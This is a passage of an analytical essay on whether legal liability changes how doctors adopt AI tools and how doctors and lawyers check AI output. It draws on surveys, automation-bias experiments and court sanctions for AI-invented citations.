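As liability rises to 25%, the vendor improves the AI for disadvantaged patients, but not by enough to make up for the doctor's added risk. Above 25%, the improvements slightly outweigh the risk. At about 33.4%, the vendor switches to a design that is equally accurate for both groups. In the model, this ends the doctor's liability, and use for disadvantaged patients jumps to 63%.

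Nearly all of the recovery therefore comes from the switch. The initial fall is also small. Under the paper's assumptions, it is at most about four percentage points wherever use recovers before the switch. The outcome can be worse if the vendor earns less per use, because use for disadvantaged patients then keeps falling as liability rises, until the vendor either switches to equal accuracy or stops serving them.

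In the example, equalising accuracy lowers the advantaged group's accuracy from 98% to 83%. Luan and colleagues find that requiring equal accuracy can even leave both groups worse off. The vendor may equalise accuracy mostly by making the AI worse for the advantaged group, and doctors, who are paid for using the AI, may start using it on disadvantaged patients in cases where the benefit is too small to justify the cost.

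The actual regulation is looser than the one in the model. The Department of Health and Human Services declined to impose strict liability for using these tools, and a difference in accuracy isn't necessarily unlawful. A doctor also can't openly consult AI less often for Black patients, because that would itself be discrimination. If the effect exists, Luan and colleagues expect to find it in decisions that are hard to audit, such as how readily a doctor consults AI when a diagnosis is uncertain.

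### What doctors use AI for

Both papers are theoretical, so neither can show how many doctors behave this way. The best recent figures on use come from the AMA's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 1,692 US physicians in January and February that uses the association's term for AI. The AMA's press release, *AI usage among doctors doubles as confidence in technology grows* (2026), puts the share of physicians who use AI in their practices at 81%. The survey report shows that this combines 72% who named at least one use with 9% who weren't sure which AI uses their practice offered. The share who named a use was 38% in 2023 and 48% in 2024, so growth has been fast even without the extra 9%, although the 2026 survey also offered a longer list of uses.

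Most of this use is for paperwork or looking things up.

| Use | 2024 | 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Summaries of research and standards of care | 13% | 39% |
| Discharge instructions, care plans and progress notes | 20% | 30% |
| Billing codes, medical charts and visit notes | 21% | 28% |
| Chart summaries | 12% | 28% |
| Draft replies to patients' messages | 9% | 19% |
| Translation | 14% | 18% |
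| Help with diagnosis | 12% | 17% |

This is roughly what we would expect if liability discouraged doctors from letting AI influence treatment. A doctor who asks AI for the standard of care and then follows it faces little legal risk, provided the summary is right. Using AI for diagnosis is riskier because it can give her an answer she has to accept or override.

The growth rates fit that explanation less well. The share of doctors using AI for diagnosis grew by about 40% in two years, compared with about 33% for billing codes and visit notes. Among doctors who considered diagnostic help relevant to their work, 45% already used it or expected to start within the year. Paperwork also carries some liability, since a wrong discharge instruction can injure a patient and a wrong note can mislead the next doctor.

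### What doctors fear

The AMA also asked doctors to rank seven regulatory actions by how much each would increase their trust in AI and their likelihood of adopting it. Clear liability frameworks ranked highest overall, and 31% of respondents put them first. The list contained only regulatory actions, so the ranking doesn't show whether liability is a bigger barrier to adoption than a tool's price or the time it takes to use.

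When the AMA asked doctors what would help them adopt AI, 88% said it was important that a trusted body had validated a tool's safety and effectiveness, and 86% wanted assurances about data privacy. Coverage under standard malpractice insurance and integration into electronic health records were also among the top requirements. Doctors who want clear liability rules may mainly want to know whether they are more likely to be sued for following the AI or for overriding it. They aren't necessarily asking for less liability.

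That uncertainty could affect whether physicians use a particular tool. In *It's still 100% on me*, Mansi, Kim and colleagues (2026) interviewed 19 US physicians and showed them a mock-up of an AI system that recommends drugs and doses. The physicians compared it with the "black box" warnings in their existing software, which alert them to a drug's serious risks. They have to click to confirm that they have reviewed a warning, and the click becomes part of the medical record. They didn't know whether opening an AI recommendation would have the same legal effect as that click, and said this would lead them to avoid the tool's information.

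They had the same worry about giving feedback. One physician wanted to correct the AI's advice for patients with several conditions, but feared that ticking a feedback box could matter in a lawsuit. Another would submit only text already in the medical notes, saying, "it's my license that's on the line, not the AI's." Liability could therefore make AI worse by discouraging doctors from reporting its mistakes, even if they keep using it.

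Mansi and colleagues recruited these physicians through online messages, personal networks and referrals, and the physicians described what they would do with an imaginary tool. So their answers are better evidence of how liability might discourage doctors from using AI than of how often it does. The physicians would avoid AI because they don't know how its advice will affect them in court, whereas the doctor in Dai and Singh's model avoids it because she does know. Telling physicians clearly what the software records, and how a court may use those records, could reassure them without reducing anyone's liability.

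Liability may also change how doctors use AI without reducing the number who use it. Natale (2025), in *Defensive medicine in the era of artificial intelligence*, suggests that doctors might order unnecessary tests, rely only on certified systems, or write long justifications for following or rejecting the AI's output. The AMA's survey would count all of these doctors as users, so the number of users would not show these practices. The article is a legal argument and has no data on how common the practices are.

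### High adoption and few lawsuits

Richard Anderson heads The Doctors Company, the largest physician-owned malpractice insurer in the United States. In February, he predicted in Medical Economics' *An unstable situation* (2026) that the legal risk of following AI recommendations that depart from the standard of care would slow AI's clinical adoption. In June, he reported in KevinMD's *Why AI has outpaced medical malpractice law* (2026) that there had been "virtually no litigation" involving the use of AI so far, which he called a little surprising.

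Several things could explain the lack of lawsuits. Most AI use is for paperwork and research, which is less likely to cause an injury that a patient can trace to the software. AI use has grown only recently and claims take time to appear, so many injuries from 2025 and 2026 may not have reached an insurer yet. A patient may also sue over a missed diagnosis without learning that AI was involved. Anderson points out that there has been little litigation against electronic health record software, because patients sue the doctors and hospitals that use it.

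Lawsuits may also be rare partly because liability has already kept doctors away from the riskiest uses of AI. But they could be rare because AI is safer than doctors fear, so we can't tell from the number of lawsuits how much liability deters doctors.

The near absence of claims suggests that a doctor's current liability risk from using AI is small, at least as her insurer sees it. She may still avoid it, since doctors' fear of lawsuits is only loosely related to their real legal risk. Anderson advises doctors to write down why they followed the AI when it departed from the standard of care, or why they didn't follow it. He says courts usually accept a reasonable judgement even if it turns out to be wrong, so such a note could protect the doctor. He also thinks that writing it makes doctors think harder about the decision, but it could equally become the kind of routine justification that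 Natale warns about.

Like Mello and Guha, Anderson thinks patients could also sue doctors for not using AI. Liability could then start to increase adoption, though probably at different times for different tools.

### Payment, integration and evidence

Doctors would have reasons to adopt paperwork tools before diagnostic ones even if nobody could sue them. Anderson says doctors used to spend several hours a day, often after work, entering data into electronic records. Software that listens to an appointment and drafts the note removes much of that work, and most groups using the better versions are pleased with them. A diagnostic tool may instead give the doctor another result to review without pay.

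Payment can encourage use in diagnosis too. Luan and colleagues describe RadNet, a large American imaging company, which began offering an AI review of mammograms for $60 in late 2022 and later cut the price to $40. Patients pay the fee themselves, and a substantial share choose to. The possibility of a lawsuit over a missed cancer didn't stop RadNet from selling the service. Its radiologists may still feel liability pressure, however, since an extra review may also help protect them.

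Integration is a separate obstacle. A hospital may have to connect a diagnostic tool to its scans and patient records, whereas a doctor can look up a research summary on a phone. Anderson says OpenEvidence, an AI system that answers medical questions with references to published research, has spread very quickly among doctors. They can use it without special equipment and read the sources before acting on an answer. Its success could therefore reflect convenience, ease of checking or low legal risk, and adoption figures alone can't separate them.

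The quality of the evidence for a tool is even harder to separate from liability. The Food and Drug Administration had authorised 1,614 AI-enabled medical devices by June 2026, and Luan and colleagues report that many reached the market with little or no published clinical evaluation. A doctor who refuses to use such a device may be protecting her patients, but she may also be protecting herself, since she would struggle to explain to a jury why she trusted it. A good clinical trial would remove both concerns, so if use rose afterwards, it wouldn't be clear which concern had mattered more.

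The national trend doesn't isolate the effect of liability either. Adoption rose from 48% to 72% in two years, so liability hasn't prevented rapid growth overall, but growth might have been faster without it, especially for diagnosis. A better test would compare doctors who use the same tool for the same pay under different malpractice rules. The AMA's report can't provide that comparison because it gives only national figures on use.

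Healthcare Economist's *Malpractice Public Policy* (2026) describes a study of childbirth whose design could be adapted to AI. The study compares states that judge doctors by a national standard of care with states that use a local one. It measures how rates of vaginal birth after an earlier caesarean changed in each group when the main US obstetricians' association revised its guidance. The idea is that a national standard tends to change only after strong evidence has accumulated, so doctors held to it may be slower to act on new information. A similar study of AI would track the use of a single diagnostic tool, such as one that flags brain bleeds, at hospitals in both kinds of state. It would also need to record how often doctors followed the tool's advice, since a doctor who runs it for the fee and ignores the result would otherwise look like an adopter.

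## Does being answerable for an error make people check AI output better?

A doctor who has to answer for an AI system's mistakes may spend five minutes checking each of its answers instead of two. The extra time makes her checking better, and benefits patients, only if she catches more mistakes. She may also write a longer note saying that she checked. That improves the record, which is mostly what a court or hospital sees, even if she looked no harder than before.

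There is little direct evidence on which of these effects liability produces. Psychologists have mostly studied accountability, the expectation of having to justify one's decisions to someone. In a thesis on the subject, Wilkins found surprisingly little research on accountability when people work with machines. Studies that vary legal liability itself are even rarer.

### Automation bias

*Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, describes two kinds of error that automation bias (relying too heavily on a machine) can cause. In an omission error, a person misses a problem because the machine didn't flag it, as when a nurse doesn't examine a patient because a sepsis tool gave no alert. In a commission error, a person follows a machine's wrong instruction without checking it, or despite better evidence.

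In one of Skitka's experiments, 80 students monitored the instruments of a simulated aircraft. Half had an automated aid that announced events and recommended a response. Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave the wrong instruction for another six. The students knew that the aid could fail and that the other instruments were always right. Those with the aid still followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions and missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.18 for students without the aid.

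Yet the students with the aid did better overall, responding correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, against 84 for the others. The aid's benefit on the 88 events it got right outweighed the errors it caused. A tool can therefore be worth using even when automation bias reduces its benefit.

The students also underestimated the aid's reliability, estimating that it announced 81% of events when it announced 94%. In Obidzinski and Oytana's model, users check too little because they overestimate the AI's accuracy. These students checked too little even though they underestimated it, so telling people the true error rate may not solve the problem.

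### Accountability for the process or the outcome

Early experiments suggested that accountability improves how people use automated aids. Burdick, Skitka and colleagues (1996), in *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias*, found less automation bias among people who saw themselves as accountable. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) then made some participants answerable for their performance. Those participants checked the automated aid more and made better decisions, according to Kupfer and colleagues (2023) in *Check the box!*. *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance* reports a similar result among 52 students identifying targets in a combat simulation. Students with a 60% reliable aid made more errors than those with an 80% reliable one, but accountability removed the difference.

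Results for professionals were weaker. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues imposed accountability on professional pilots flying test scenarios and found no significant effect on their performance. This may be because professional pilots already know they answer for the safety of a flight. Pilots who said they felt accountable did double-check the automation more, but careful pilots may be more likely to feel that way.

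In their 1999 review, *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability*, the psychologists Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock concluded that accountability makes people think more carefully only under particular conditions. People need to know in advance that they will have to explain themselves to a well-informed audience whose views they don't know. The audience should also care about accuracy, and care more about how the decision was made than how it turned out. Careful work can satisfy an audience that judges the process, but someone judged on the outcome can still be blamed for bad luck.

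Malpractice law only partly meets these conditions. Negligence formally depends on the process, since the test is whether the doctor met the standard of care. But patients sue only after a bad outcome, and jurors know about it. Doctors may also be able to guess jurors' views. People who know an audience's views tend to move towards them, which gives a radiologist another reason to accept AI flags that he doubts.

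### Telling people that they are responsible

Kupfer and colleagues tested the effects of responsibility and warnings on 93 people, mostly students. Each participant used an AI dashboard to choose five of ten job applicants, then did the same for a second job. Each time, the dashboard's assessments of three applicants were wrong, which participants could discover only by opening its more detailed pages. One group read that European data protection law required them to verify the dashboard's assessment, that the decision was their responsibility, and that they would have to explain it afterwards.

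These participants felt more responsible than the control group, but they didn't check significantly more. In the first task they opened an average of 10.5 of the pages with detailed ratings, compared with 8.3 in the control group. People who had instead read a warning that similar systems make errors opened 15.2. The warning increased checking and made people rate their own decisions more highly, but it didn't detectably improve whom they chose. Participants in every group chose more than four of the five best applicants on average, so there was little room for improvement.

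Liu and Wu (2026) ran the experiment closest to a test of liability rules, reported in *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis*. They randomly divided licensed Chinese physicians into four groups and analysed results from 96 of them, 24 per group. The groups read different statements about how responsibility was divided between physicians and the AI's developers. Each physician diagnosed ten written cases, saw advice from GPT-5.2, and could then change any diagnosis that differed from the AI's.

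| Responsibility | Final diagnoses correct |
| --- | --- |
| No special statement (control) | 59.2% |
| Physician fully responsible | 59.6% |
| Physician and developer equally responsible | 49.6% |
| Reminders of responsibility when physician and AI disagree | 71.7% |

Liu and Wu read too much into the second row when they take it as evidence that liability pressure alone may not overcome automation bias. Physicians in the control group probably assumed that they were fully responsible already, so the statement gave them no new information. The more useful comparison is between full and equal responsibility, where accuracy differed by ten percentage points. The direction fits the economic models' prediction that people take less care when someone else bears part of the loss. The evidence for that difference is thin, though (p = 0.047, one of six comparisons), and nobody in the trial could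 be sued.

The reminders worked best, but it isn't clear that responsibility was the reason. The trial didn't test a reminder to look again that left out responsibility, which might have worked just as well. The trial also shows that physicians who reconsider more often don't necessarily reconsider better. The equal-responsibility and reminder groups changed their diagnoses at similar rates, both higher than the control group's, but the reminder group ended up the most accurate and the equal-responsibility group the least.

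### Bonuses and liable sellers

Money can also give people a reason to check carefully. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) reports an experiment in which a bonus for accuracy didn't raise human raters' overall accuracy, with or without AI help, though it seemed to help on harder items. The paper also cites earlier work in which higher pay reduced over-reliance on AI. A bonus may therefore help most where extra effort can change the answer, but it isn't the same as the threat of a ruinous loss.

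Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter (2011), in *The Economics of Credence Goods*, varied liability in a laboratory market without AI. Their 936 participants traded a service like car repair, where the seller knows what the customer needs and the customer doesn't. In the basic version of the market, sellers without liability gave a cheap, useless treatment in 53% to 60% of the cases that needed an expensive one. Under the liability rule, which made this impossible, trade rose from about half of all possible deals to 82%, and the share of possible gains that the market achieved rose from under 20% to over 80%.

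This is good evidence that liability can stop experts from cheating and make customers more willing to hire them. But we can learn little from it about checking, because the sellers learned the right treatment automatically and at no cost. A lawyer reviewing an AI draft may want to get it right and still miss a mistake. Liability also didn't stop all the cheating. When customers couldn't verify which treatment they had received, liable sellers charged for the expensive one in 75% of the cases where they had given the cheap one. A client who can't tell whether anyone checked an AI draft could similarly pay for a check that never happened.

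### Professionals with flawed AI advice

Recent trials show how well professionals catch AI mistakes, but none gave some participants more to lose than others. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 physicians in Pakistan had 75 minutes to diagnose six cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. All had completed 20 hours of training that covered how to evaluate AI output. The half who received sound recommendations for every case scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for those whose recommendations contained deliberate errors in three cases.

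The second figure averages cases with flawed advice and cases with sound advice. If both groups did equally well on the cases with sound advice, the physicians given flawed advice scored only about 62% on the three with flawed advice. About 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. The trial had no group without AI, so it measures the harm from bad advice only relative to good advice.

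Three other studies recorded how professionals' judgements changed with AI. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 dermatology physicians answered questions alone and then again after seeing an AI's answer and sources. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) describes a trial in which eight pathologists reviewed the same cases with and without AI, four weeks apart. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts judged whether the share of tumour cells in a sample was above 25%.

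| Task | Judgements | Wrong alone, right with AI | Right alone, wrong with AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dermatology questions | 736 | 110 | 23 |
| Lung pathology | 5,264 | 477 | 32 |
| Tumour cell estimates | 560 | 29 | 38 |

AI help raised the dermatology physicians' accuracy from 70.8% to 82.6%. The counts in the lung pathology trial imply a rise from about 83% to 91%. The AI was wrong in 120 of the 5,264 observations, and only 12 of the 32 losses met the trial's strict test for harm from adopting an AI error. In the tumour cell study, the AI led experts into error more often than it corrected them, but that result depends heavily on how often its advice was wrong.

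Speed and accuracy don't always improve together. *AI Consilium* (2026) reports a 2025 trial in which physicians using GPT-4 made better decisions about patient care but took longer. In an earlier trial, *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), access to GPT-4 didn't significantly improve physicians' diagnostic reasoning, even though GPT-4 did well on its own. A hospital that expects AI to save time may find that doctors need that time to check the output.

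### Why willing checkers miss errors

The dermatology study shows how checking an AI's sources can mislead people. Before giving a final answer, the physicians had to judge whether each source supported the AI's answer. In 48 cases, a physician's initial answer was right and the AI's was wrong. Physicians kept their correct answer in 23 of the 25 cases where they thought no source supported the AI, but in only 8 of the 23 where they thought at least one did.

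Relying on the sources was generally reasonable, because the AI was right 92.9% of the time when most of the physicians rating a question found a supporting source and 65.8% of the time when they didn't. But physicians found it very hard to reject an occasional wrong answer that came with a plausible source. Physicians who already doubted their own answer may have read the sources more generously, so the sources may not have caused the whole difference. Fluent explanations can cause similar trouble. *AI Consilium* cites a randomised study in which biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and showing them visual explanations didn't remove the effect.

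*Investigating physician trust in AI systems* describes an experiment in which wrong advice about chest X-rays swayed physicians whether the researchers labelled it as coming from an AI or a radiologist. A professional who knows that AI makes mistakes may still find a confident second opinion persuasive.

Checkers also have little to gain from reviewing accurate AI, because they rarely find errors. Suppose careful review takes effort worth $5 to an employee and catches half of the AI's errors. If the AI is wrong 10% of the time, she needs a bonus of $100 per error caught to justify the effort. If it is wrong 1% of the time, she needs $1,000. As with the manual sepsis screen, a firm that bears the full loss may be right to check less as errors become rare. In an example in *Counting the Bandages* (2026), checking every line of a financial brief is worthwhile only if the brief's error rate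 is above 4.5%.

*Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) proposes planting errors in some of the work. If a firm plants them in 10% of tasks, the employee's bonus can fall from $1,000 to about $92, because she now has a good chance of finding an error. The planted errors must resemble the AI's real ones, or she will learn to spot only the fakes. The firm could also use the share she catches to measure how well she checks, which it can't learn from her signature alone.

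Time pressure can make mistakes worse without making them more common. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, experts switched from a correct judgement to a wrong one about 7% of the time with or without time pressure, but their estimates were further from the truth when they had to hurry. Counting only the wrong switches would have missed this effect.

Checkers can also lose the skill that checking requires. In experiments on supervising automated equipment, people who had used the most automated aid had trouble returning to manual control. Similarly, a junior lawyer who has only edited AI drafts may not know what a good draft should contain, and she won't learn it by being liable for errors.

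Even experts find omissions hard to catch. *For the record*, a review of software that drafts medical notes from recorded appointments, points out that a reviewer has to notice what is missing as well as correct what is written. Reminders that appear only when the doctor and the AI disagree can't help with an omission that both have missed.

### Time to check

Human review can work very well. *For the record* reports that it reduced clinically significant errors in notes produced by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. A doctor reviewing such a note has an advantage over most people who check AI output, because she was at the appointment and can compare the draft with what she remembers. But in one simulation clinicians took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each AI draft, which would add up to an hour and a half a day for a doctor who sees 20 patients.

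*Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* examined AI-drafted notes from real clinics. Of the 960 notes with editing data, 14.9% had no edits. Some doctors changed an average of 1.9% of the words and others up to 69.3%. An unedited note may have been accurate, so these figures don't show who was careless. The doctor's signature wouldn't show it either, because it looks the same whether she studied the note or only glanced at it. Greater liability could therefore make doctors more diligent about signing notes without making the notes any safer.

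A doctor's employer usually decides how much time she has. Suppose she handles 40 AI-assisted cases a day, and five more minutes of checking on each would cost $20 and prevent $120 of expected harm. The extra checking would be worth the cost, but it would take 200 minutes a day that her schedule doesn't have, and doubling her liability wouldn't change her schedule. To protect herself, she could order more tests, write longer notes or stop using the AI, all of which add costs and may do little for patients. Shefali Patil, a management researcher quoted by Healthcare in Europe, warns that expecting physicians to interpret AI flawlessly makes them hesitate and threatens patient care. That is a prediction rather than a measured effect, but the experiments give little reason to think that more pressure would give doctors the time or information they lack.

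A court that weighs the burden of a precaution against the harm it prevents should also count the time spent checking. According to JOLT Digest, the burden of checking a diagnostic AI includes the checker's time and mental effort. In the example, the hospital could pay $800 a day for extra staff time and prevent $4,800 of expected harm, but the doctor can't make that choice herself, however much she stands to lose.

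## Have sanctions made lawyers and consultants check AI output?

A lawyer who files an AI-drafted brief has less excuse for not checking the AI's work than a doctor with 40 cases a day. She signs the brief herself, so she is clearly responsible for it. If the AI has invented a court decision, her opponent can show this by looking the decision up, and has a strong incentive to do so. She can also compare citations with real court records for free, using tools from the non-profit Free Law Project (Hicks 2026, *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*). If the threat of punishment makes any professionals check AI output, it should make lawyers do so.

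The punishment is usually a sanction, a penalty that a court imposes on someone who breaks its rules. A judge can sanction a lawyer for a false citation even if it harmed nobody, whereas a malpractice claim requires an injured client.

### The duty to check

Under Rule 11 of the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a lawyer who signs a filing certifies that she has made a reasonable inquiry and that existing law, or a serious argument for changing it, supports her claims. This became an AI issue in 2023 with *Mata v. Avianca* in New York, where the plaintiff's lawyers filed a brief citing seven cases that ChatGPT had made up. Judge P. Kevin Castel imposed a $5,000 penalty and wrote that "a fake opinion is not 'existing law.'" He found bad faith because the lawyers had avoided learning the truth and had then misled the court.

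The American Bar Association issued Formal Opinion 512 in July 2024. According to Vaquill (2026), a legal data company, the opinion tells managing lawyers to set clear policies on AI and says that the amount of checking depends on the tool and the task. This flexibility is sensible, but it lets a hurried lawyer decide that a tool she trusts needs little checking.

The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, considered a stricter rule that would have required everyone who filed a document to certify either that they hadn't used generative AI or that a person had checked its output. The court dropped the idea after commenters pointed out that lawyers already had a duty to be accurate, as its chief judge, Elrod (2026), recounts in *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions*. In that case, the judges listed 16 invented quotations and five other serious misstatements in a single reply brief,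 and ordered the lawyer to pay $2,500. The rule might have reminded her to check, but she could also have signed the certificate as carelessly as she signed the brief.

### Who gets caught, and what they pay

Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris, keeps a database of court decisions about AI-invented material. It held 2,334 cases worldwide in November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). In October, Vaquill counted 1,492 entries from the United States, of which 885 involved people representing themselves and 587 involved lawyers. As Charlotin explains in *AI Hallucination Cases*, the database covers decisions that make more than a passing reference to the use of AI, and many of them end in a warning rather than a punishment. The database leaves out false citations that no judge noticed.

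The next table gives the US figures that *Confronting the Hard Numbers Behind Lawyers, AI, and Phantom Precedents* (Langham, 2026) takes from the database.

| | 2025 | 2026, to 27 July |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All US entries | 524 | 668 |
| Self-represented people | 308 | 405 |
| Lawyers | 208 | 256 |
| Entries with a monetary sanction | 97 (19%) | 58 (9%) |
| Entries with a disciplinary referral | 59 (11%) | 21 (3%) |

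The last two rows show that people whose false citations entered the database in 2026 were about half as likely to pay anything as those in 2025. This is evidence against the ongoing crackdown Langham describes. A change in the share of lawyers can't explain the drop, because they made up about 40% of the entries in both years. Some of the 2026 cases were probably still waiting for a final order, so the gap may narrow.

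Lawyers have had to pay more often than people who represent themselves. Of the 587 US entries involving lawyers, 158 (27%) record a payment of more than $1, with a median of $3,000. Bloomberg Law's *Big Law Grapples With AI-Fueled Pro Se Surge, Rising Legal Costs* reported at least 24 monetary sanctions against self-represented people by March 2026, the largest above $66,000. The database then held 412 US decisions about them, according to eDiscovery Today's *Hallucinations by US Lawyers Aren't as Bad as You Think*, so about 6% had to pay.

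Sanctions for lawyers range from a reminder to take care to being struck off. The largest US monetary sanction, $110,204 in an Oregon case, includes the other side's legal fees. In June 2026 the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ordered lawyers to pay $2,500 each and suspended them from practising before it for six months. An English tribunal struck off a registered foreign lawyer who had used misleading AI-generated citations to defend himself in a disciplinary case (Rose, 2026, *Lawyer struck off for using fake AI-generated cases before SDT*). A majority of the Seventh Circuit only reminded a lawyer to take care, although a dissenting judge found "an astonishing number" of wrong or invented citations in the brief (UIC Law Library, *Oozing Into the Courts*).

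### When a large firm gets it wrong

A lawyer at Gordon Rees Scully Mansukhani, a firm with more than 1,600 lawyers, filed documents with invented citations while representing a creditor in an Alabama hospital's bankruptcy, and denied having used AI. The firm later admitted that her denial was false and called itself "profoundly embarrassed", according to Bloomberg Law's *Gordon Rees Admits AI Misuse in Hospital Bankruptcy, Repays Fees* (2025). It paid more than $55,000 to cover the legal fees of the hospital and its lender. In November 2025 the judge publicly reprimanded the lawyer, who had by then left the firm, and declined to sanction the firm further, as ABA Journal's *BigLaw firm won't be sanctioned for hallucinated cases after paying attorney fees* reports.

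Gordon Rees's payment was far above a typical fine, but it came to about $34 per lawyer. The firm probably worried more about the headlines and the loss of clients' trust.

Firms that had already adopted an AI policy and trained their staff have still submitted court filings with fabricated citations or quotations. In July 2025 a federal judge in Alabama disqualified three lawyers at Butler Snow, another large firm, from a case. Bloomberg Law's *Butler Snow Attorneys Disqualified Over Fake AI Case Citations* (2025) reports that the judge treated the firm's repeated warnings and controls as a reason that a fine and reprimand would not be enough. In November 2026 a Delaware judge ruled on the conduct of a lawyer who chaired his firm's AI subcommittee. The firm had a policy and had trained more than 200 employees. When the lawyer learned that quotations in his brief didn't exist, he removed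 the quotation marks but left his inaccurate account of the cases in place. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the judge spared the firm and made the lawyer pay $2,500 himself.

In these two cases, a written policy made the employees look worse, and in Delaware it may also have helped the firm. As with De Chiara and colleagues' conditional rule, a written policy can shift a loss without preventing it. A firm that thinks only about sanctions has a good reason to write a policy and run a training day. It has less reason to pay a second person to open every case a brief cites, although that would catch more mistakes. Some courts have started to demand evidence of the checking. In its June order, the Ninth Circuit made the sanctioned firm certify its filings for two years, and a federal judge in Georgia told a lawyer to attach to every document a sworn statement that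 he had personally checked its citations and quotations.

### Are small firms more careless?

In October 2025 Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy fellow at Stanford, looked up the lawyers behind 114 US decisions in Charlotin's database. *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?* counts 129 firms and government offices. Of these, 90% were lawyers working alone (65) or firms of 2 to 25 lawyers (51). Only 11 were larger firms.

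Small firms would also make up most of a list of firms picked at random, because nearly all law firms are small. Comparing lawyers rather than firms is fairer. The American Bar Foundation's count for 2005 found that about 75% of lawyers in private practice worked alone or in firms of up to 20. If that is still roughly right, lawyers in small practices appeared in these decisions about three times as often as lawyers in larger firms (90/75 against 10/25). But many lawyers at large firms work on deals and never file a brief, and the difference disappears if small practices write 90% of court filings.

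Detection may differ too. A large firm that discovers a false citation can withdraw the brief and pay the other side's costs, perhaps before a judge writes about it. The plaintiff's lawyers were the subject of 56% of the decisions, and the defendant's lawyers of 31%. Plaintiffs' lawyers may make more mistakes, or they may face better-staffed opponents who look up every case.

Small practices also tend to use different tools. Only 34 of the 114 decisions named the AI system, and 18 of those involved ChatGPT. Research products made for lawyers should be safer because they search real case law, but UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which such products hallucinated in 17% to 33% of tests. Newer versions are probably better. The more worrying problem is that lawyers may not know what their tool does. In a Los Angeles case, outside lawyers for the insurer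 State Farm admitted that invented cases had appeared across eight filings. Brinsa, in *Legal AI Can Fail Before It Answers*, reports that the lawyer responsible mistakenly thought her AI platform was connected to the firm's subscription to Westlaw, a legal database, and had checked the citations there. A bigger fine wouldn't have corrected that misunderstanding.

Pfefferkorn attributes much of the problem to heavy caseloads and a lack of reliable help. The economic models predict that people who bear more of the loss will check more. A lawyer who works alone pays her own fines and has nobody else to blame, so the models imply that she will check more than an employee of a large firm. If solo lawyers really do make more of these mistakes, time and staff must matter more than how the loss is divided, although some solo lawyers may also have little money to lose.

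Five lawyers, all from solo or small practices, appeared in more than one decision, and one of them appeared in four within 30 days. He may have filed the later briefs before he heard about the first order, so his repeat appearances don't prove that sanctions fail.

### Mistakes per AI-assisted case

More lawyers now use AI, so the number of false citations could rise even if each lawyer checked more carefully. The useful figure is the number of mistakes per AI-assisted filing. To estimate it, someone has to find out how many filings involve AI, and that is difficult. Stanford HAI's *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses* reports that one detector flagged anywhere from 10% to 98% of the same complaints, depending on its settings. (A complaint is the document that starts a lawsuit.)

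The Stanford researchers dealt with this by calibrating their detectors on nearly 1,000 filings in which judges had found fake citations, because those filings almost certainly involved AI. They then estimated what share of complaints looked more like these filings than like ones from before ChatGPT. In Santa Clara County, California, the share was more than a third in 2026, excluding debt collection cases. Focal News' *Stanford Study Finds AI Use in Bay Area Civil Lawsuits Surged* (2026) reports that the share among people representing themselves rose from 19% in 2024 to 72% in 2026, when it was about a third among lawyers.

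The table gives a rough national estimate, assuming federal courts resemble Santa Clara. According to The Decoder's *The AI justice gap solution*, people without lawyers filed 41,490 federal civil cases in the 2025 fiscal year, or 16.8% of the total, so lawyers filed about 205,000. The table combines these figures with a full-year estimate of the database's US entries, scaled up from Langham's count.

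| | Self-represented | Lawyers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Federal civil cases a year | 41,490 | 205,000 |
| Share using AI | 72% | 33% |
| AI-assisted cases | 29,900 | 68,000 |
| Database entries a year, at 2026's pace | 710 | 450 |
| Entries per 100 AI-assisted cases | 2.4 | 0.7 |

These rates overestimate how often judges catch an AI-assisted filing, because the database includes state courts and a single case can contain dozens of filings. They are also a poor measure of how often AI makes mistakes, since many false citations go unnoticed. Lawyers' use of AI is easy to underestimate, because a lawyer is more likely than her client to rewrite a draft, and rewriting makes AI text harder to detect. Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* cites a study in which paraphrasing AI text cut detection accuracy from 70.3% to 4.6%. If lawyers' use has been underestimated,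 their true rate is even lower.

On these assumptions, judges therefore catch self-represented people at least three times as often as lawyers per AI-assisted case. Deterrence could explain the difference, because a lawyer can lose her licence and other people seldom pay anything. So could training, just as well, because lawyers know where to look up a case and how to tell whether it supports the argument, while a tenant fighting an eviction may not know that ChatGPT invents cases.

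The change over time is a better test, but there is too little data to settle the question. In the first seven months of 2026, entries for self-represented people ran at 2.3 times their 2025 pace. Their use of AI nearly quadrupled between 2024 and 2026. Their mistakes per AI-assisted case fell by about 40% if all of that growth came in 2026, but more than doubled if it all came by 2025. Entries for lawyers ran at 2.2 times the 2025 pace, so their mistakes per AI-assisted case fell only if their use of AI more than doubled in a year.

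### The fall in 2026

The database's worldwide quarterly count has recently fallen. Robert reports 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 so far in the fourth. AI use has almost certainly kept growing, so if these figures are right, the number of cases per AI-assisted filing has fallen faster than the count.

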